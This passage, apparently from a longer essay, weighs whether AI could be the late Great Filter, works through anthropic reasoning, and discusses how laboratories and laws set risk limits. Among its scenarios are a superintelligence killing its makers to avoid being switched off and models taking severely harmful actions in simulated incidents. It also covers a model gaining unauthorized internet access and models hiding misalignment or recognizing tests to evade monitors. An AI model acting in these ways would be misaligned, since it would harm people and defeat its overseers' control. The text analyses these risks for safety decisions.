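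Repairs can lower the estimate again if there is good evidence that they work. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what they would do in a real system. It has also agreed to let METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents independently. The managers would be wise to wait for findings like METR's before lowering their estimate, since most of the evidence so far comes from the company that built the models.

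## Whether AI could be the late filter

The managers' near misses are evidence only about AI. The empty sky may be evidence about other civilizations, but nothing in it so far points to AI. Garrett has tried to connect AI to the empty sky.

### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and naturally develop AI, then superintelligence (AI that far surpasses its makers). He describes two ways this could end them. Rival groups could turn early AI into weapons that make decisions faster than their owners can follow, which could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

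A species living on several planets could lose one and learn from the loss. But progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, while settling other planets requires overcoming limits on energy, materials and human bodies. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. If other civilizations meet these problems in the same order, most collapse before they can spread, and the typical one can communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

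He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors, which are fairly well known, multiply to about 0.1 suitable planets a year. For the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise on such a planet, Garrett uses optimistic values that also multiply to 0.1. The galaxy then produces one new civilization every 100 years, so:

civilizations in the galaxy now ≈ 0.01 × average lifetime in years

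A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations, which Garrett considers consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any. He concludes that governments urgently need to regulate AI worldwide and that humanity should work harder to settle other planets. He calls such regulation very difficult, if not impossible, because countries have different priorities and some will bend the rules.

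The searches are also consistent with much longer lifetimes. If civilizations lasted a million years, the formula would give 10,000 of them, or one for every 10 million stars. The strictest radio limit so far is about 1 in 100,000 stars, and it applies only to extremely powerful transmitters. That limit allows an average lifetime of up to 100 million years.

Garrett's argument also depends on the optimistic values. He mentions that biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude smaller. If the chances of life, intelligence and technology multiplied to 10⁻¹² instead of 0.1, we should expect to find nobody else in the galaxy even if civilizations lasted 10 billion years.

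With the optimistic values, however, a filter that stops "almost all" civilizations isn't strong enough to explain why none has filled the galaxy. One new civilization every 100 years adds up to 50 million over 5 billion years. If one in a million survived its AI, 50 would have had time to fill the galaxy. Garrett takes the lack of galaxy-wide civilizations as further support for a filter, but his reasons for expecting AI to come before space settlement apply to a typical civilization, and the filter has to stop the exceptions too.

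### Why the silence does not single out AI

AI affects Garrett's calculation only through how long civilizations last, so anything else that ended them as quickly would give the same answer. Depopulation, which Dougan proposed as a filter in 2026, is slower but would explain the lack of detections just as well. Dougan reports that births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan's model projects that fewer than 10,000 people would be left soon after the year 3000 if the rate settled at 1.35, or by 2434 if it fell to 0.6, which Dougan gives as South Korea's present rate. With a lifetime of 1,000 years, Garrett's formula gives ten civilizations in the galaxy, and searches so far would probably have missed them.

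We should expect silence whether the late filter is AI or depopulation, so the Bayes factor between the two hypotheses is about 1. If the managers think a late filter is twice as likely to be AI as depopulation, they should still think so after observing the silence.

Exceptions also weaken the case for depopulation as a late filter, because a minority that kept having large families would eventually make up most of the population. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has reversed a falling birth rate, but sixty years of data from one planet can't show that no civilization ever does.

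Garrett has one good reason for giving AI a higher prior than, say, asteroids. Any civilization that builds radio telescopes will probably build computers too, so nearly all of them would face the danger of AI, and at about the same stage. But this argument is about how technology develops, and it would be equally strong if we had detected signals from many civilizations.

### A takeover should be visible

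One difficulty with the idea that AI is the late filter is that a superintelligence would still exist after killing its makers. Garrett himself writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Hanson had noticed the difficulty years earlier, writing about the disaster that might lie ahead of us that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible."

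*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", builds on this remark and refers readers to a fuller treatment by Grace. An AI that took over and expanded would rebuild its surroundings as thoroughly as any other expanding civilization, so it counts toward q and can't be what makes q small. The post adds that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect AIs to take over and expand, because if it does, many civilizations have reached our stage and none has produced such an AI.

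The objection doesn't show that AI is safe. The post gives the example of a planet with a 1 in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life. If intelligent life does arise there, it has only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The rarity of intelligent life would explain the empty sky, but superintelligence would still be very dangerous to the planet's inhabitants.

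De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, estimated how much of the intelligence we could detect would be artificial. He ran the Drake equation many thousands of times with randomly drawn factors, once for biological civilizations and once for AIs. The AIs had to pass an additional filter but typically lasted a million years, compared with 1,000 years for biological civilizations. In 48% of runs the Milky Way had at least one detectable AI, in 16% it had only biological civilizations, and in 36% it had neither. When AIs typically lasted 100 million years, the share of runs with at least one detectable AI rose to 75%.

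These percentages overstate AI's dominance, because De Visscher counts a galaxy as AI-dominated whenever it has a detectable AI, even if biological civilizations outnumber it. In the first set of runs, AIs and biological civilizations were about equally common. Still, if AIs usually outlive the civilizations they replace, the silence becomes harder to explain. De Visscher's results also depend on life being fairly common. When he made the origin of life much less likely, the galaxy was empty in about 95% of runs.

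### Takeovers too fast to see

Perhaps AIs do expand, but so quickly that hardly anyone sees them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a wave of machines would cross the galaxy and arrive only 100 years after the light from its departure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses Hanson's version of this idea in *Once we can see them, it's too late*. He writes that since nobody has swallowed us up yet, it's no surprise that we aren't in the tiny window when we could see them coming.

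Olson and Ord give a formula for the size of that window. When the light from a civilization's first expansion has filled a sphere, the civilization itself has filled a smaller sphere inside it, whose radius is v times as large, where v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The smaller sphere takes up v³ of the volume. People can see the civilization without yet being overrun in the rest:

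share of the volume from which it is visible = 1 − v³

This share is 0.88 at half the speed of light, 0.27 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99. So very fast expansion does make other civilizations hard to see. But it also makes it less likely that our own region would still be free. Suppose that, on average, ten expanding civilizations started early enough and close enough for their light to have reached us by now:

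| Speed | Expected number visible | Chance that our region is still free | Chance of seeing none, if it is free | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 29% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.07% | 7% | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.006% | 74% | 0.005% |

The last column is the same at every speed because we see no civilizations in the sky and none here, and any civilization too fast to be seen on its way would probably have arrived. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that colonization would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave of expansion would have.

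If we could only ever have found ourselves in a free region, the third column arguably shouldn't count, but our date would then be evidence, as it is in Hanson and colleagues' model. If fast expanders were common, most civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do.

Even if the reply worked, it would not show that AI is the late filter. Another commenter points out that we would see what we see now even if every civilization survived the arrival of superintelligence unharmed and then expanded at nearly the speed of light. If nearly all civilizations survive, there is no late filter.

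### AI as a weapon

The objection applies only to AIs that survive and spread, so it doesn't count against Garrett's first mechanism. A nuclear war fought with AI weapons could destroy the machines along with the people. A group that used AI to design a pandemic could kill everyone and leave no AI able to run a factory or a starship.

A war that leaves survivors only causes a delay, however, as Bostrom said of collapses in general. To act as a filter, the weapons would have to destroy virtually every civilization early in its development. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter that comes after the invention of self-replicating probes doesn't help explain the silence, because the probes can carry on without their makers. Such probes need AI to function, so AI would have to become capable of destroying a civilization before it could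 run the probes. That could easily happen on one planet, but for AI to be the filter, it would have to happen on nearly all of them.

### AI that destroys and then stops

A superintelligence could also kill its makers and then never leave its star system. Commenters on the forum post mention an AI whose goals don't require resources from other stars, such as one that has found a way to stimulate its own reward signal and pursues no other goal.

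The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio have argued in Scientific American that organic brains may be close to their limits in size and processing power, while electronic ones have no such limits. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* says they also suggested that AI need not be expansionist, because the laws of evolution might not apply to it. The paper replies that an AI is unlikely to be aggressive enough to kill its creators and yet have no interest in expanding.

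That is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because an AI could kill its makers to stop them from switching it off and have no other ambitions. But an AI worried about being switched off might also worry about asteroids, its own breakdowns and visitors from other stars, and a second home would protect it from all of these. A more serious difficulty is that AIs with different makers and goals would all have to stop at the same point. In the managers' example with the high p, 10¹⁷ civilizations have reached our stage. If most of them ended in a takeover, fewer than about one in 10¹⁷ of the resulting AIs can have expanded where we could see it.

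### Quiet expansion

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) suggests that AIs would expand inconspicuously. The threshold in his account is a space industry that AI can run, repair and extend without supplies from the home planet. A civilization past this point would need little of its energy to reach other stars. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometer of solar panels in space would collect in a few hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach the roughly 10,000 targets within 100 light-years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, the network could grow to between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

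Ivliev thinks an AI would have good reason to do this. A civilization in one place can lose everything in one accident, so distant backups are worth having if:

chance of such an accident × value of what would be lost > cost of the backups

Even a small chance of disaster justifies the backups because they take so few resources. The probes would be small and mostly dormant and would use little power, so surveys for waste heat would miss them.

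The astrophysicist Sergey Popov reached the opposite conclusion in a Russian article published the same year. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilizations to increasingly leave large decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for anyone else. Galactic expansion might then lose its appeal if its main motives are prestige and romance. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* adds conquest to the motives that a rational AI would reject.

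If Popov is right, AI makes q small without hurting anyone, and the adviser's warning that nearly all civilizations fail is true only in the sense that they never become visible. Ivliev objects that rationality depends on goals, and that universal refusal is a strong assumption when a single old civilization could seed a large region. His inequality omits the risk that a distant backup might become a rival, which a cautious AI could consider worse than the accident the backup was meant to guard against.

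Quiet expansion is the best answer to the visibility objection, since an AI that took over could be as inconspicuous as any other civilization. But Ivliev doesn't believe the galaxy is full of quiet machines. At 1% of the speed of light, probes could cross it in about 10 million years, so if even one old civilization within reach had passed the threshold, he would expect to find something in the solar system or nearby. He concludes that probably none did, and that the filter comes before the threshold. He lists AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) as one of several challenges at that earlier stage that civilizations may fail to meet in combination.

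He also admits that searches for alien artifacts are underdeveloped. Nobody has checked most of the places where a dormant 10-kilogram object could be, so the failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The managers can include quiet takeovers in the 10% chance they gave to survivors being invisible, as long as they remember that the survivors might not be human.

### Three outcomes

Since q counts an expanding takeover as a success, the managers have to split it. Suppose that civilizations like ours have three possible futures, and that the managers consider two hypotheses equally likely:

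| Outcome | If expansion is easy | If expansion is hard | Average before SIA | Average after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers expand | 60% | 6% | 33% | 11% |
| AI takes over and expands | 30% | 3% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Nobody expands | 10% | 91% | 50.5% | 84% |

q is 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.09 on the second. Under SIA, the managers divide the weight on each by its q, as before. This changes even odds to 10 to 1 in favor of expansion being hard, and the last column is the new average.

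The chance of an expanding takeover falls by two thirds, the opposite of what the adviser wanted to show. The chance that humans expand also falls by two thirds, so humans remain twice as likely as AI to expand.

Those odds stay fixed only because the example assumes that AI accounts for a third of expansions on both hypotheses, which means that whatever makes expansion hard hinders humans and machines equally. Slow spacecraft might do that, but many other obstacles would not. Suppose instead that when expansion is hard, AI's makers manage it 1% of the time and AIs 8% of the time, perhaps because only machines can survive the journey. Before applying SIA, humans have a 30.5% chance of expanding and AI has a 19% chance. Afterward, humans have about a 6% chance and AI has a 10% chance. A takeover has become less likely, but AI is now more likely than humans to expand.

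A short formula covers both cases:

chance of an expanding takeover after SIA = new mean of q × average share of expansions that are takeovers

This is 16.4% × 1/3, or 5.5%, in the first case and 16.4% × 0.61, or 10%, in the second. The managers use the average share from their pre-SIA prior because applying SIA doesn't change their estimate of who wins when somebody does.

Nor are expanding takeovers the only way AI could destroy its makers. The 84% in which nobody expands includes civilizations that died in AI wars, AIs that stopped, depopulation and contented people who stayed at home. Returning to the original table, suppose that AI ruins the makers in some fixed share of the cases in which nobody expands:

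| Share of non-expanding cases that AI ruins | Total risk from AI before SIA | Total risk from AI after SIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| One tenth | 22% | 14% |
| One third | 33% | 33% |
| One half | 42% | 47% |

The break-even point is one third because that is also AI's share of the expansions. SIA moves probability from futures in which somebody expands to futures in which nobody does. This raises the total risk from AI only if AI ruins a larger share of the futures without expansion than of those with it. To decide whether it does, the managers would need to know how AIs behave after a takeover and how often people misuse them. Depending on the answers, applying SIA to the same observation of the sky could raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

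### Whether AIs belong in the reference class

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the answer depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. Grace found that SSA's implications for the filter vary with the reference class, and including AIs gives very different results from excluding them.

To see this, ignore other planets and take the three averages from before SIA: 33%, 16.5% and 50.5%. Suppose that there will be 200 billion humans in total if nobody expands and 200 trillion if humans do. If AI takes over, there will be 200 billion humans and 200 trillion AIs. SSA then divides the weight on each outcome by the number of observers in the class:

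| Reference class | Humans expand | AI takes over and expands | Nobody expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.05% | 25% | 75% |
| Humans and AIs | 0.07% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Only people at our stage | 33% | 16.5% | 50.5% |

As in the doomsday argument, successors make a future less probable only if the reference class includes them. The probability of a takeover therefore rises from 16.5% to 25% in the first row, which excludes them, and falls to 0.03% in the second, which includes them. The managers could change the estimated risk by a factor of about 750 by redefining the class, without learning anything about AI.

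Including AIs doesn't settle the matter either, because it would still be unclear how to count them. A superintelligence that ran a million galaxies might count as one observer, one for every copy of its program, or one for every moment of its thought. If it counts as one, adding it to the class makes almost no difference and the risk goes back to 25%. If it has no experiences, it may not belong in the class. Both 25% and 0.03% come from the doomsday argument, so managers who reject that argument have no reason to use either figure.

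## How far this should move laboratories and governments

The managers now have to use the adviser's arguments to make a decision about one training run. Their staff estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000, and the managers' limit is 1 in 100. Facts about other civilizations could change the estimate. Whether they could also change the limit depends on how the managers chose it.

### Estimates and limits

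A risk estimate is a belief, so evidence should move it. A risk tolerance depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the good that the run could do. In the simplest version, success is worth b, a catastrophe costs L, and the run is worthwhile if its risk is below:

highest acceptable risk = b ÷ (b + L)

A risk limit of 1 in 100 suits managers who think a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. If they then decide that it would be 9,999 times as bad, because it would also prevent all future lives, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The laboratory then has to cancel the run, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

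The level of tolerable risk also depends partly on facts, because they affect the stakes. If other dangers are almost certain to end humanity soon, an AI catastrophe would prevent fewer future lives. The adviser's warning could therefore raise the level of tolerable risk as well as the estimate of the risk. That would be a poor excuse for recklessness, since an AI catastrophe would kill the more than 8 billion people alive now, however long humanity would otherwise last.

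Who chooses the limit also matters. A laboratory collects much of the benefit from a run, while everybody bears the risk, so managers who count only their own gains and losses will accept more risk than a government should. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that, in the same document, the company Anthropic gave investors that warning and stressed the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

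### What laboratories go by now

The leading laboratories mostly express their limits in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" its risks, and for a Critical model it also requires this during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework leaves these people to judge what is sufficient.

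Capability tests determine which level a model has reached. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Beyond testing what a model can do, its makers need to know how it will behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company tries to find out. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The company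 has held models back when it needed more time to meet its standards. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would eventually like to have a full safety case for each run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about the risk of a system, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

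The company Anthropic used to have a firmer commitment to pause AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of its policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), justifies the change on the grounds that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The policy now recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what its rivals do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it does promise to delay development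 until it has such an argument.

The policy also requires regular risk reports, which must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. The amount of risk the company will accept therefore depends partly on what other laboratories do.

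### How a risk rating changes

The second of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It breaks the danger from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) into separate claims and rates most of them in words. For example, Anthropic considers "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, and says it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

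Much of the argument depends on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerously misaligned is 1%, and that monitors would notice the misalignment 90% of the time and never raise false alarms. If they notice nothing, the Bayes factor is 0.1 and the probability falls to about 0.1%. If the model hides well enough that they would notice only half the time, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and if they would never notice, it stays at 1%. Failing to see hidden misbehavior is a selection effect too, but staff can measure it by planting misbehavior and counting how often the monitors catch it. The company lists as a limitation of the report that models may be better at hiding, or at recognizing tests, than it believes.

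New direct evidence has already changed Anthropic's risk ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also found an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company is also less confident that automated AI research poses a low risk, partly because models now score near the top of its best tests.

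METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR thus counted the lack of major incidents as evidence of low risk, and did not correct for an anthropic shadow.

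In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August report as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, these terms affect how much confidence a reader should place in the review.

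### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these laws and for the European Union's AI Act. Neither state's law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

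OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's practices to the Californian and European rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one where a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets a threshold for the size of a harm but not for its probability. It also puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same category as human extinction, which would kill over 100 million times as many. A government that wanted a numerical limit would need several, with a much stricter one for extinction.

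These procedures do not require anthropic reasoning. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company's staff to report on threat models, tests, safeguards and any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". The adviser could try to include the apparent absence of other civilizations among those other considerations. But the August report's case on misalignment rests on tests, monitoring, experience with earlier models and experiments in which researchers tried to produce misaligned models.

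### An estimate above 10%

Some experts are much more worried than the official ratings might suggest. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company Anthropic, puts the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a personal judgment, without a calculation that others can check. It also covers systems that nobody has built yet, and Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

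A high risk of catastrophe over a decade is compatible with a low risk for each training run. If every run carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, about 105 runs would add up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. Several laboratories could easily start that many large runs in ten years. The managers' staff and Hubinger could therefore agree about the risk, even though their numbers differ by a factor of 100.

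It is hard to tell how much weight an expert's estimate deserves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized the company Anthropic for relying on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to assess, since nobody can compare them with past results.

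Before applying an anthropic factor to an expert's risk estimate, the managers should ask what went into it. Someone who says 10% may already have raised the figure because of the Fermi paradox, in which case applying the factor would count that evidence twice.

### A factor of 5 with 20% credence

Suppose the adviser has an argument that multiplies the odds of an AI catastrophe by 5, and the managers think there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound. Both numbers are invented, and the adviser has not justified the 5, because the same observation of the sky could lower the estimate instead, depending on how AIs behave after a takeover. But the example shows how managers should factor such an argument into a decision.

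If the direct estimate is 10%, the odds are 1:9. The factor changes them to 5:9, which is a probability of about 36%. The managers give this result a weight of 20% and the original estimate a weight of 80%:

80% × 10% + 20% × 36% = about 15%

When the estimated risk is small, giving credence c to an argument with Bayes factor B multiplies the estimate by about 1 + c × (B − 1), which is 1.8 here.

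| Direct estimate | If the argument is sound | Average | Compared with a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18% | Below it before and after |
| 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.2% | Goes from below to above |
| 10% | 36% | 15% | Above it before and after |

The argument changes the decision only if the direct estimate is between about 0.56% and 1%. The managers' estimate is 0.1%, so they can go ahead. The adviser would need a factor of about 48 to stop them at the same 20% credence.

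A laboratory with an estimate of 0.7% would do better to look for more direct evidence than to argue about philosophy. If it ran a test that a safe system always passes and a dangerous one passes only a tenth of the time, a pass would lower the average from 1.2% to about 0.13%. The staff could also check whether their safeguards would fail together, which multiplied the risk by 25 in the earlier example of three safeguards.

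A government faces a different calculation because it is responsible for all the runs. With 100 independent runs at 0.1% each, the total risk is about 9.5%. If the adviser's argument is sound, it applies to every run, and the total rises to about 39%. The weighted average is 15.5%, an increase of six percentage points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for a single run. That is a large increase in expected harm, but a government whose limit was 1% should already have acted at 9.5%, without the evidence about other civilizations.

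The factor also does little to settle whether a careful laboratory should keep competing. If its run has a 0.1% risk and a rival's has a 0.3% risk, the rival's run remains about three times as dangerous after the factor raises both risks. The gap also grows, which strengthens the case for getting ahead of the rival, but the higher total gives a government more reason to stop both.

### When one rule outweighs the rest

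The argument for a late filter under SIA involved a factor of 10²⁵, not 5. A factor that large makes the estimated risk practically 100% if the argument is sound, so the average estimate cannot be lower than the probability that the argument is sound. Managers who gave the argument a 20% chance would have to put the risk at 20% or more, however well their model did in tests. Even a 2% chance would put their risk estimate at twice their limit.

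This can get much worse if the managers average the multipliers instead of the two answers. In the example with the factor of 5, the argument multiplies the weight on catastrophe by 5 and leaves the weight on safety alone. With 20% credence, the average multipliers are 1.8 and 1, and a 10% estimate becomes 16.7%. But a Bayes factor is only a ratio, so we could equally say that the argument leaves the weight on catastrophe alone and divides the weight on safety by 5. The average multipliers are then 1 and 0.84, and the same estimate becomes 11.7%.

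With a factor of 10²⁵, this arbitrary choice between descriptions determines the result. On the first description, someone with a one-in-a-billion credence in SIA should still multiply the odds by about 10¹⁶, while on the second, that credence has almost no effect. The managers should therefore average the answers, so that a rule they give a one-in-a-billion chance can raise their estimate by no more than one in a billion.

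This still leaves a philosophical opinion as the main influence on a safety decision. If the managers avoided this by following only the rule they consider most probable, they would ignore SIA completely at a credence of 49% and accept it completely at 51%, which is a strange way to treat a question on which philosophers are divided. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids averaging over rules, but introduces a dispute about whether the managers care about totals or averages.

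SIA may not imply near-certain catastrophe. When the managers allowed a 10% chance that survivors would be invisible, SIA raised the probability that almost nobody survives from 1% to only about 9%. In the alternative scenario, half of all civilizations survive, so the overall chance that a civilization like ours fails rises from 50.5% to about 54.6%. If the managers give SIA 20% credence and make no update under the other rules, that chance rises to 51.3% instead.

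That increase of 0.8 percentage points covers every cause of failure over the whole future. If AI accounted for a third of it, and that risk were spread evenly over 100 training runs, the managers' estimate for this run would rise from 0.1% to about 0.103%. Almost all of the factor of 10²⁵ went into raising p.

These numbers depend on invented priors, so the managers should not hide them inside a single estimate. The staff could report the direct estimate first, then explain how it would change under each rule and why. If the decision is the same under every rule, nobody has to settle which rule is right. If it differs, the board or a regulator can see that the decision depends on a disputed rule and not on a fact about the model.

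### What to do about a late filter

Suppose the managers do come to believe in a late filter. People who share that belief disagree about what follows from it.

Hanson has always concluded that we should take more care. After reading Grace's thesis, he set aside disasters that would be visible from a distance, leaving dangers such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and a world government that stops growth. He again recommended refuges, which would protect people against most of these dangers because a virus, for example, cannot search for survivors. He still thought that almost all of the filter was probably behind us, but he was unwilling to risk the future on that belief.

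Hanson's advice gives a laboratory a reason to stop people from using its models to design viruses. It gives less guidance on how to contain the models themselves, and a refuge might not help against an AI that could search for the people inside. The advice also applies only if care makes a difference, which depends on the kind of filter.

Suppose the managers think that civilizations like ours fail either 10% or 90% of the time, and consider the two rates equally likely. A precaution that would prevent a tenth of the failures then raises our chance of survival by 5 percentage points on average. SIA shifts the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the 90% rate, which raises the average gain to 8.2 points and makes the precaution more valuable.

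Suppose instead that there is a 99% chance that half of civilizations survive and a 1% chance that almost none do, and that the precaution is useless in the second case. Before applying SIA, the average gain is again about 5 points. SIA, with the same allowance for invisible survivors, lowers it to 4.5 because the precaution can't prevent the added danger. SIA therefore supports more care if the danger is moderate and slightly less if it is almost inescapable.

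Carl Shulman has taken the second possibility further, arguing that if nearly every civilization fails, our adopting a precaution is itself evidence that it won't work, since others have probably tried it. In the example with the high p, 10¹⁷ civilizations have reached our stage. If a tenth of them took some precaution, and it gave each a one-in-a-million chance of going on to expand, there would be 10 billion visible civilizations, yet we see none. Being aware of the Great Filter can't be what saves us either, because many of the others must have thought of it too.

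On this view, we should look for precautions that hardly anyone else would have taken, perhaps because some accident of our history made them possible. But if there is a 9% chance that nothing works, an ordinary precaution loses only 9% of its expected value, so the managers should still take it if it was clearly worthwhile before.

Shulman's argument also assumes that survivors expand. If a million civilizations signed treaties against building superintelligence, and the treaties kept them safe but at home, we would see the same empty sky. The empty sky is therefore evidence against precautions that would let a civilization spread, but not against those that would keep it alive at home. This matters for governments considering Garrett's call for worldwide regulation, since strict limits on AI might work by giving up expansion.

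A third position is that delaying AI could be dangerous. If the filter consists of pandemics or wars, and safe AI would protect us from them, every year of waiting leaves us exposed. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%. Suppose also that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying us each year, and that safe AI would halve that chance. Delay would then remove 0.5 percentage points of risk and add only 0.05, so waiting would be much safer. The other dangers would have to exceed 1% a year before hurrying became the safer choice.

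A late filter doesn't imply a yearly risk that high. Even if other dangers were 99.9% certain to destroy us within 10,000 years, the yearly risk would average only about 0.07%. The case for hurrying also assumes that AI would protect us, and Shulman's reasoning applies to that assumption too. Other civilizations could have built AI for the same purpose, so if nearly all of them died anyway, it either failed to protect them or came too late.

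The last position is that human extinction might waste less of the universe than it seems. If SIA is right and expansion is possible, other expanding civilizations may be fairly common, and some would eventually settle much of the space that our descendants could have reached. An AI takeover would be different if the AI expanded, because it would occupy that space itself and keep the others out.

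Suppose the space we could reach is worth 100 if our descendants fill it, 60 if other civilizations fill it, and 0 if an AI does. Suppose also that other civilizations would fill 70% of it if nothing spread from Earth. If a pandemic kills everyone, the space is still worth 0.7 × 60, or 42, so the loss is 58. If an AI takes over and fills the space, the loss is 100. Someone who accepts these values has some reason to care more about the quality of whatever spreads from Earth, and less about extinction from causes other than AI.

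This recommendation doesn't require AI to be any more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does depend on whether the others would use the space well. If the value of what they did with it were −60, instead of 60 as in the example, the loss from the pandemic would be 142, and preventing the pandemic would matter more than preventing the takeover.
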